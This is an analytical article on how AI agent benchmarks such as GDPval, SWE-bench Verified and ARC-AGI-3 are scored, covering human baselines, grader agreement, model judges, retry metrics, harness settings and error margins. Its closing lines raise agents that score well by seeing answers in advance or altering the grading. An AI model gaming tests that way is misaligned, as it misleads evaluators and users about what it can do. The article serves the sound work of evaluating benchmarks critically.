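Errors in the time estimates affect more than the dollar values. If the humans needed half the estimated time, GPT‑5.2 would be between five and six times as fast as a professional, rather than the more than 11 times OpenAI reports, and any estimate of savings would also shrink. The finding that models do worse on longer tasks also depends on sorting tasks by these estimates. A control with second experts would solve most of the problem, because researchers could time them.

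### What researchers recommend

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argued that comparing machines with people accurately requires testing the people rigorously too, and that machine learning had no agreed standard for doing so. Unequal test conditions are a particular concern. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, a review of such comparisons, draws on the distinction between competence and performance. A test can understate people's abilities as well as a model's, for example when a professional is tired, badly briefed or using unfamiliar software.

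More specific advice comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology. It asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how they performed, and what resources they had. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test, and justify a human summary measure that is neither the mean nor the same as the model's. These questions apply just as well to office work:

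| What to report | GDPval | ChatGPT agent's internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | At least five per occupation | Not given |
| Qualifications | At least four years' experience | "Top performers" |
| Recruitment | Described in detail | Not given |
| Resources and conditions | Different interfaces from the models'; AI use not given | Not given |
| Performance of other humans on the same tasks | Not given | Not given |

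GDPval does fairly well, though most of the detail about the people in the comparison appeared only in the conference version of the paper. Patwardhan and colleagues also disclose there that they collected no demographic information beyond region and work experience, and that they did not serve as baseliners or graders themselves. The ChatGPT agent announcement would fail on nearly every point. Similar gaps appear outside OpenAI's tests of office work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked reports from three AI developers against the *STREAM* criteria and found many details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three.

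### Is one expert a demanding enough standard?

Defenders of GDPval can reply that even one strong expert's work is a much harder standard than an exam's answer key. A model can pass a multiple-choice accounting test without building a usable spreadsheet, but to beat the expert on a GDPval task, it has to produce a complete piece of work that another professional prefers. The newsletter Import AI made a similar point when GDPval came out, calling such tests "ecologically valid", meaning that they resemble real working conditions.

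Having only one human per task is a weak reason to dismiss the scores. The overall score averages over 220 tasks by many different writers, so one person's careless work can't change it much. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ from writer to writer. If the pay arrangements made everyone hurry, or if writing the tasks gave everyone an advantage in doing them, that would affect all 220 comparisons and remain in the average.

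Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that they could eventually replace the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models, so that the test stays difficult as models improve. The test would still show which models are improving, but someone would have to keep hiring professionals to learn how the models compare with them.

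## How is the work graded, and how much depends on the grader?

Even when a model is compared with a well-chosen expert, its score depends on who or what judges the work. Testers use three main methods: pairwise comparisons, rubrics and automatic tests. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with different weights, that a judge uses to score a single deliverable. An automatic test is a program that checks the result, usually by running code the agent wrote.

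Suppose an agent builds a budget spreadsheet for a charity. A program can confirm that the columns add up, and a grader with a rubric can check whether the budget includes a reserve. A finance officer who compares the spreadsheet with a colleague's version might notice that the agent is counting on a grant the charity probably won't get, a problem nobody thought to include in the rubric. But the officer might also prefer the agent's version for its nicer charts.

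### How experts compare deliverables

In GDPval, experts from each task's occupation graded the work. They received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their rankings. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, every model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

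An hour is still far less than the nearly seven hours OpenAI estimates the work itself takes. In that time a judge can read a report or try out a spreadsheet but can't redo the analysis behind it, so they may miss an error in a formula. The win-or-tie rate also counts every loss the same, however much worse the model's deliverable was. About 3% of the severity ratings for GPT‑5's losses were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

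The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone, and they acknowledge that experts may have guessed where some of the work came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A judge who recognises AI work could mark it down out of resentment or be lenient because it is impressive for a machine, so it isn't clear which side this would favour. Researchers could ask judges to guess which deliverable came from a model, then check whether those who guessed correctly gave different verdicts.

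### Does polish stand in for substance?

The original results suggest that appearance may strongly affect grades. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT‑5 stood out for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly, and Claude Opus 4.1 for aesthetics, such as slide layout. Claude had the higher win-or-tie rate, and GPT‑5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. The prompt that removed the black squares from GPT‑5's PDFs also reduced the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, because the prompt also told the model to check its work against the request.

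Formatting is part of professional work, and a client can reasonably complain about slides with text running off the page. But it would be a problem if judges preferred the better-looking deliverable without noticing that its content was worse.

Results by file type are consistent with that suspicion but don't confirm it. Claude did best on formats such as PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. GPT‑5 led on plain text, which has little formatting, but win rates there were low overall. Models may win on other formats partly because of polish, or the text tasks may be harder for them, since Patwardhan and colleagues warn that these tend to come from different occupations. A better test would put the human's and the model's content for the same task into one plain template and have judges compare them again.

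It is also unclear whether the win rates by file type include ties. The researchers' cost analysis defines the win rate as how often experts rate the model's deliverable better than the human's. But its figure for GPT‑5 is 39.0%, close to the 38.8% that OpenAI later gave for wins and ties together and well above OpenAI's 35.5% for clear wins. If judges declare more ties on slides than on plain text, including ties would exaggerate the gap between the two file types.

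There is also evidence that judges reward substance. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that model rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy where the correct answers were known. In law, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes preference studies by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which experts named hallucinations (invented or false statements) as a primary factor in choosing between two otherwise comprehensive responses.

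These findings make it unlikely that GDPval scores mainly reflect appearance. They give weaker support to the comparison with humans, because the models can be ranked correctly even if they all have an unearned advantage over the professional. If every model makes neater slides than a busy accountant, polish won't change which model comes first, but it could lift several of them past parity with the accountant.

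Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, tries to separate substance from presentation in AA‑Briefcase, a test based on business projects that last several weeks. According to the company, a rubric covers whether the agent found the requirements, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Judges then compare two models' submissions, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The headline rating combines all three results, but readers can check them separately to see whether a model is scoring well mainly because of its presentation.

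### How often do graders agree?

Patwardhan and colleagues gave a verdict for the model a score of 1, a tie 0.5 and a verdict for the human 0. If two experts grade the same deliverable and give scores H₁ and H₂, their agreement is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Two identical verdicts count as full agreement, a win and a tie as half, and a win and a loss as none. The researchers averaged these scores over pairs of graders and then over deliverables. Average agreement was 70.8% among human experts and 65.7% between human experts and an automated grader, a model that OpenAI trained to imitate their judgments.

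These percentages overstate how well the graders agree, because graders who ignored the deliverables would still often agree by chance. Suppose two graders independently choose the model 40% of the time, a tie 15% and the human 45%. They would give the same verdict in 0.40² + 0.15² + 0.45² = 38.5% of comparisons. In another 25.5%, only one of them would declare a tie, which counts as half an agreement. Their agreement rate would therefore be 38.5% + 12.75%, or about 51%.

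With that split, the experts' agreement was about 40% of the way from chance to perfect, and the automated grader's was about 30%. Measured from chance, the automated grader therefore reached about three-quarters of the human level of agreement, although Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as "only 5%" below that level.

Chance also helps explain why agreement is highest for weak models. GPT‑4o's win rate was only 12.5%, and two graders who each chose it at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 78% of comparisons, because both would usually choose the human. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to weak models' work being easier to tell from a human's, which is probably also part of the reason.

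When new experts reviewed GPT‑5 deliverables that had lost to the human's, they preferred GPT‑5's version in 23% of their ratings. This fits the overall agreement rate of 71%. Ignoring ties, graders with that rate disagree in 29% of comparisons, and in half of these, or 14.5% of all comparisons, the first grader chose the human's version. GPT‑5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a second grader should reverse about 14.5/61, or 24%, of those losses.

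### What grader error does to the score

Disagreement doesn't always mean that somebody made a mistake, since two competent lawyers can want different things from a brief. But it is useful to work out what would follow if it did. Assume that there are no ties, that one deliverable is truly better in each comparison, and that every grader picks the wrong one with probability *e*, independently of the others. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

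(1 − *e*)² + *e*².

Setting this equal to 0.71 gives *e* ≈ 0.176, so each grader is wrong about 18% of the time. If the model is truly better on a share *w* of tasks, graders will choose it in a share

*w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*e* ≈ 0.176 + 0.648*w*

of comparisons. The table also shows what would happen if three graders voted on each deliverable and only the majority verdict counted.

| Model truly better | Individual verdicts for the model | Majority verdicts for the model |
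|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% | 67% |
| 81% | 70% | 76% |
| 100% | 82% | 92% |

Random error pulls every score towards 50%. A model that is better on 81% of tasks appears to win 70%, and one that is better on every task appears to win only 82%. Collecting more individual verdicts makes the average more precise but does not correct this pull. If the errors behind the 71% agreement rate are random, GPT‑5.2's score, which is above parity, understates its lead, while the same errors raise the scores of weak models.

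The assumption that graders are equally likely to err on every task is too simple. It implies that even a model whose work was always worse would win nearly 18% of comparisons, but GPT‑4o won only 12.5%. Graders must make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is obviously worse and more when the two are close, so 82% isn't a real ceiling either.

The assumption that judges' errors are independent matters more. Suppose a model's work is truly better on 45% of tasks, but on a fifth of the others every judge wrongly prefers it because of its charts. Those tasks would add 11 percentage points, so the model would appear to beat professionals with a 56% win rate. The judges would also agree on all of those tasks, so a high agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem. Random error can hide a model's superiority, but over many comparisons only a shared bias can make a model look superior when it isn't.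 Examining some deliverables much more thoroughly, for example by having experts rebuild the calculations, would test the usual verdicts better than measuring agreement.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric narrows the question a grader has to answer. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, created the *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* (PRBench) with 1,100 finance and law tasks from 182 professionals. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria weighted from −10 to +10, so a response can gain points for good advice and lose them for harmful or incorrect advice. A second group of experts checked whether the criteria were clear and valid, and agreed with 93.9% of them.

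Rubrics also show where a model falls short, which a preference for one document over another would not. Scale AI found that models often reached the right conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning, which matters to a lawyer who has to defend that conclusion.

A rubric can assess only what its writers anticipated. The grader may also lack the material needed to check a claim. In AA‑Briefcase, Artificial Analysis gives the grading model the task instructions, the criterion and the submission, but not the source files it cites. The model is told to judge citations on whether they are present, specific and well formed. An agent could therefore invent a figure, attach a convincing reference and pass, unless another criterion specifies the correct figure.

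Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's legal benchmark checks for hallucinations separately from the rubric. One model lists statements in the deliverable that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second, more sceptical model reviews each flagged statement. A deliverable with even one serious hallucination scores zero, whatever its rubric score. The check doesn't cover statements about the law itself, so an incorrect account of a court ruling is penalised only if it fails one of the rubric's criteria.

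### When the judge is a model

Experts are slow and expensive, so most of these newer tests use models as graders. On PRBench, OpenAI's o4‑mini agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. On this evidence, o4‑mini can replace a human grader with little loss of reliability. But PRBench's graders decide whether a response meets one written criterion, which is much easier than choosing between two reports, so the result doesn't show that models can judge whole deliverables this well. The percentages also can't be compared directly with GDPval's, since chance agreement depends on how often responses meet the criteria.

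OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval is based on GPT‑5. Patwardhan and colleagues found that its verdicts matched the experts' less well when it judged capable OpenAI models, which they connect with earlier research showing that models often favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for example when grading required internet access or a programming language other than Python. They recommend using human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

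Bias towards models from the grader's own family would be a particular problem in a self-reported result, because the developer could be using one of its models to grade another against a human. OpenAI didn't identify the judges behind GPT‑5.5's 84.9%. If they were OpenAI models, that figure would be weaker evidence than the 70.9% that human experts gave GPT‑5.2.

GDPval‑AA, run by Artificial Analysis, uses only models as graders. Agents do the 220 public GDPval tasks with the same scaffold, and a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task. The first version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to systems-analysis.ru's wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version, 2.1, draws one of three judges for each comparison: GPT‑5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The submissions are labelled A and B and shown in random order. A tie counts as half a win for each model,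 and the statistical model allows for judges that sometimes pick the wrong submission, much like the error rate *e* above.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each score has a margin of error of at least 25 points, so the order of the three could easily be different. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51% of comparisons.

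The ranking doesn't suggest that judges just favour models from their own developer. Meta and Moonshot have no judge on the panel, while OpenAI has one but no model among the top fifteen entries. Nine of the fifteen are Anthropic's, which could reflect good models, a biased judge or both. Artificial Analysis tested for this bias in its legal benchmark, which used a different panel, and found little. If all three judges favoured, say, longer or more structured documents, that bias would be harder to detect, and using a panel wouldn't remove it.

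GDPval‑AA doesn't rank human professionals, so a model that gains 200 points could still be below them or could have been above them all along. The ranking is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, which isn't always possible with OpenAI's own announcements.

### Code that passes the tests

Programming seems to avoid these disagreements because automated tests can check the code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a patch. One set of tests checks whether the patch fixes the problem, and another checks whether it breaks anything that worked before.

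A patch can pass both and still be unacceptable to the project. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, examined this in its *Research Update* (2025) using 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests that the human developers had written, and it passed those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and found none that they would have merged (added to the project) without changes.

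Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. None of the four included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours to do the whole task. The agent's work would therefore still have been useful, but four patches are a tiny sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

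For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and they weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

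METR therefore treated 68% as the standard, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower on average than they did on the automatic tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

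The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR didn't include this uncertainty in its margins of error. The conditions also favoured the human patches, which had already been through review, whereas the agents got one attempt and no feedback. METR says that it isn't claiming a limit on what agents can do, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap could be smaller now.

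METR suspects that similar lessons apply to GDPval‑AA. GDPval's expert comparisons are less exposed to this problem, since a judge who looks at the whole deliverable can penalise poor documentation or bad style. But GDPval judges don't have to decide whether they would accept the work, as the maintainers did with each patch. Even when experts gave the work their full attention, nearly a third of what a project had once accepted failed a second review, so some disagreement over quality is probably unavoidable.

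### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests can also be too strict. A test written around one developer's solution may require a particular function name or error message that the problem description doesn't mention, and a model that solves the problem another way will fail.

In February 2026, OpenAI argued that SWE‑bench Verified was no longer a good measure of progress. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably much lower among the other 362 problems, because models tend to fail problems whose tests reject correct solutions. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE‑bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and again found tests that reject correct solutions.

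Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE‑bench Verified were faulty, but in September 2026 it rated the benchmark "Flawed". METR found less of a problem when its maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one problem, though with so few cases the true share could be as high as about 19%. METR's check also misses a faulty test if the patch was bad for other reasons, so its result and OpenAI's don't necessarily conflict.

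These errors don't cancel out. Suppose a model passes 70% of the problems, but a third of its passing patches are unacceptable, and the tests wrongly reject acceptable patches for another 5% of the problems. Its real success rate would be about 52%. Another model that also passes 70% could have a considerably higher real success rate if it had fewer unacceptable patches among those that pass and more acceptable ones wrongly rejected.

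FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition built with open-source maintainers, combines hidden tests with a rubric for what a maintainer would require. It gives no credit to a change that fails an essential check. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, OpenAI's GPT‑6 Luna applies the rubric, so the score again depends partly on a model's judgment.

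## How do the number of attempts and the settings change the score?

An agent may produce a good report on its first attempt at a task and a poor one on its second. Its score therefore depends on how many attempts the tester allows and which of them counts, no matter how good the graders are. The score also depends on the prompt, the reasoning effort and the scaffold, and a developer that tests its own model usually chooses all of these.

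### First attempts, best attempts and every attempt

Pass@1 is the success rate when an agent attempts each task once, or the average over single attempts. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

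Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%, and the chance that it succeeds all four times is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

| Measure | Result | What it tells a user |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | How often the first attempt is good enough |
| pass@4 | 97% | How often four attempts include a good one |
| pass^4 | 13% | How often four uses in a row all go well |

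A programmer with a reliable set of tests can run the agent four times and keep whatever passes, so the 97% is a fair guide to how often they will get a working result. For a firm that has the agent run its payroll every week, the 13% is more relevant, because only about one month in eight would have no failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives similar advice: use pass@*k* where one success is enough, and pass^*k* where customers expect the agent to work every time.

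Allowing four attempts raises a score less when tasks differ in difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT‑5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four, so there must be many tasks it almost never solves. Most of its single-attempt failures were on tasks it also failed in four attempts. GPT‑6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so most of its single-attempt failures were on tasks it could solve but didn't solve every time.

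Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured consistency more directly by running coding agents ten times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved an average of 34.4% of the problems in a single attempt (its pass@1 score). It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Someone who needs a dependable agent could therefore rely on it for fewer than half as many problems as its pass@1 score suggests.

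### Who picks the best attempt?

With best-of-*N*, the agent makes *N* attempts and a selector picks one to submit. The selector can be a person, a program or another model. With oracle selection, the tester picks the attempt with the highest true grade, which gives the best result any selector could get from those attempts.

A realistic way of choosing among attempts may raise the score much less. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it reported a pass@1 of 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Running up to eight attempts and submitting the one in which the agent stated the highest confidence raised the score to 44.4%. A user could also get this gain, since choosing by confidence doesn't require knowing the answers.

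The oracle@64 measure in the same announcement does require the true grades. OpenAI doesn't name the test in its footnote, but says the measure applies to tasks graded on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. That scale fits the investment-banking benchmark, which has hundreds of criteria per task, better than the pairwise comparisons behind the "roughly half" claim.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues tried best-of-4 with GPT‑5 as the selector, which read the request, the reference files and four submissions, then picked one to send to the human judges. A customer could do the same. The researchers calculated that one GPT‑5 attempt cost about 1/474 as much as the human work, so four attempts would cost less than 1% as much, plus the cost of the selector. The savings would be much smaller if a professional had to read all four versions.

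### GDPval's prompt and effort experiments

Patwardhan and colleagues also ran GPT‑5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and both scored higher with more effort. OpenAI ran GPT‑5.4 at a higher setting than GPT‑5.2, so some of the 12-point rise between them may come from additional computation.

The tuned prompt that got rid of GPT‑5's black squares was essentially a detailed checklist for catching faults such as cut-off or overlapping text. If the model found a problem, it had to fix it and go through the list again. With this prompt, the agent looked at its own deliverables in 97% of runs, up from 15%, but most of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues credit the prompt with the 5-point rise in the win rate. But they also introduced best-of-4 and let the agent fetch material from the internet, and those changes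 may explain some of the rise.

They describe the prompt as general and not fitted to particular questions, and most of it would be good advice in any office. But they also used it to tell the model not to link to its files, because the interface where people would view the work didn't support links. A new user of ChatGPT wouldn't know which mistakes to warn the model about, though a firm that used it every day would probably learn.

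The set-ups also differed between developers. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its consumer interface to include its new file-creation feature. They gave OpenAI's models web search, a tool for running code, and many preinstalled libraries for handling documents, images and data. It isn't obvious which developer's models this favoured, since Claude used a scaffold its developer had built for customers, while OpenAI's models used one built by the people who made the test.

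The original gap of about 9 points between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT‑5 therefore reflects these set-ups as well as the models. If the 5-point gain had carried over to GPT‑5's published score, it would have closed more than half the gap.

### The highest score at any effort level

According to a note below the results for GPT‑6 Astra, each score is the highest achieved at any effort level, and OpenAI tested its models in its research environment or through its API, the service developers use to build on them. ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a user's request) and tools can differ.

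Taking the highest of several scores tends to overstate performance, because the highest may partly reflect luck. Suppose a model does equally well at six effort levels, but each measured score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the six would average about 1.9 points above the true score. The effect is much smaller when one level is clearly better than the rest, because that level would nearly always score highest. Reporting the highest score is also a milder problem than choosing which whole tests to publish.

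Other footnotes describe changes for particular tests. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra, but apparently not Sol, an extra message asking for "clean, mergeable code" and no unnecessary test files. Astra scored 53.3% on the main version and Sol 47.5%, and the message may explain part of the difference. OpenAI says it didn't optimize the message for the test and that the message resembles one in Codex, its coding product. The message makes Astra's score more relevant to Codex users but less useful for comparison with Sol's.

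Limits can have a larger effect. On a new test of exploiting recent browser vulnerabilities, Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. OpenAI reports that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Both scores are valid, but the second is more useful to a customer whose agent has no such limit.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides the clearest evidence of how much a scaffold can matter. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions an AI needs compared with human players.

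OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT‑5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept a history of past moves with brief notes, but deleted the oldest part once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn, with less and less of its history available.

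OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning from one action to the next and turned on compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of deleting the oldest part. With these two settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows an even larger difference for the newer model. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels, once with its Standard harness and once with a Provider Adapter that keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction:

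| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra at the lowest effort setting beat its best Standard result by 34 points. Effort made little difference to the score with the adapter but a large difference with the Standard harness, although "low" did worse than "none" there. The 99.9% that OpenAI published is the highest score in the adapter column, and it came from "high" effort rather than "max". The highest-scoring run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the highest-scoring run with the Standard harness.

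OpenAI's results table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol, which is a Standard score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that its own launch coverage used the misleading one. The improvement is still very large. The table's comparison with other developers has the same flaw. It lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but according to The Next Web, that model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

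The harness probably matters less for office work than ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to remember what it learned over hundreds of actions, so losing its reasoning after each one is unusually damaging. A GDPval task requires one deliverable from a full brief, and the 5-point gain from the tuned prompt and new scaffold is a better indication of how much the set-up matters for that kind of work. The effect on long projects with many files may be somewhere in between.

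The computing resources available to an agent can change its score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of technical work at a command line, and changed only the computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than under strict limits.

Giving the agent up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and made no clear difference to the score. With more than that, the agent could install large software packages and run programs that would otherwise have run out of memory. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the resources for version 4.0.

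### Does the customer have the same set-up?

OpenAI defends strong set-ups by arguing that retained reasoning and compaction are standard in ChatGPT and Codex, and that it trains its models to work with them. A test that removes them measures the model under conditions few customers would choose. On this view, 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do in actual use, and 62.7% mainly shows how well it performs without its usual memory. The settings are also available to any developer who uses OpenAI's API.

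ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize also believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores.

An accountant can't predict from either score what an ordinary ChatGPT subscription will do with a client's accounts. The accountant may use a lower effort setting, write a two-line request and accept the first result. A firm with its own templates, checklists and software could get more out of the model than OpenAI did. A developer's score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what customers will get, even if the developer used the best set-up it had.

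The strong set-up deserves more weight when the question is what AI can do, because a success with realistic tools is a real success and good prompts are easy to copy. OpenAI, for example, published its GDPval prompt. How the ordinary product handles an ordinary request matters more to someone deciding whether to buy an agent. Developers could serve both purposes by publishing two pass@1 scores, one from the product's default settings and one from the best set-up, with the cost of each.

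### How precise is a score of 70.9%?

Settings can shift a score in one direction, but chance also affects it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's lowest and highest scores across ten runs with the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that many agent benchmarks report a single run with no margin of error.

GDPval's original design is much better than that, with nine comparisons per model for each of its 220 tasks. Suppose OpenAI also collected 1,980 comparisons for GPT‑5.2 Thinking, which won or tied 70.9%. If all *n* comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

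1.96 × √(0.709 × 0.291 / *n*),

which is about 2 points for *n* = 1,980.

But nine verdicts on the same task aren't independent. If a task suits the model, most of the nine will probably favour it. In the extreme case where they always agree, eight of the nine add no information, so *n* is effectively 220 and the margin is about 6 points.

Statisticians call this clustering. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish for handling it. With *m* verdicts per task and an average correlation of *ρ* between them, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1). For GDPval, *m* is 9:

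| Correlation between verdicts on a task | Equivalent number of independent comparisons | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,980 | 2.0 points |
| 0.2 | 762 | 3.2 points |
| 0.4 | 471 | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 220 | 6.0 points |

The true margin is probably between 3 and 4 points. When experts graded the same deliverable, their agreement was about 40% of the way from chance to perfect, which suggests a correlation near 0.4. But most pairs of verdicts on a task are about different attempts, and these should agree somewhat less.

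Anyone with the full data could calculate the margin of error rather than guess it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging all the results for each task, then calculating the margin from those averages. For GDPval, that would mean using 220 averages instead of 1,980 verdicts. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this clustering tripled the standard error.

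Miller also explains why more attempts can't remove all the uncertainty. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + variance between attempts / *K*) / *n*.

More attempts per task reduce only the part of the score's variance that comes from chance differences between attempts at the same task. In Miller's example, where tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, going from one attempt to four halves the total variance, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Any further reduction requires more tasks.

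These margins are small enough to support GDPval's main findings. GPT‑5.2 Thinking's 70.9% is about 10 points above the win-or-tie rate for parity and 32 points above GPT‑5's score. But the 1.9-point difference between GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5 could easily be due to chance. With a correlation of 0.4 between verdicts, each score has a margin of about 3.3 points. Comparing the models task by task would narrow the margin on the difference, because some tasks are hard for both. But even if their results had a correlation of 0.5, that margin would still be about 3.3 points.

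Scores for single occupations are far less certain, because each has only five tasks in the gold subset. If a model won all five, and the verdicts on each task always agreed, its true win rate in that occupation could plausibly be as low as 48%. The usual formula for the margin of error is useless here because it gives zero whenever a model wins every task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that such formulas are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and even the full gold subset is that small.

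Even the 6-point margin is calculated as if the 220 tasks were a random sample, but OpenAI picked the occupations by sector, total wages and the share of digital work. This causes no error in a claim about only those 44 occupations, but for a claim about professional work in general, the tasks have to be treated as clusters grouped by occupation. If results were always the same within an occupation, the test would have only 44 independent observations and the margin would be about 13 points.

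That calculation would still assume that OpenAI picked the 44 occupations at random. OpenAI deliberately chose high-wage, mostly digital ones, so a margin of error can't be used to estimate how the model would do in other occupations. Measuring that requires writing tasks for them, as *Joules-to-GDP* did for 36.

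## Can an agent score well without being able to do the work?

Margins of error allow for chance, but not for an agent that already knew the answers or tricked the grader. A student who knows little accounting can still get a good mark in an exam by seeing the paper beforehand, finding the answer sheet during the exam, drilling on past papers, or altering the marks. All four have counterparts in AI testing.

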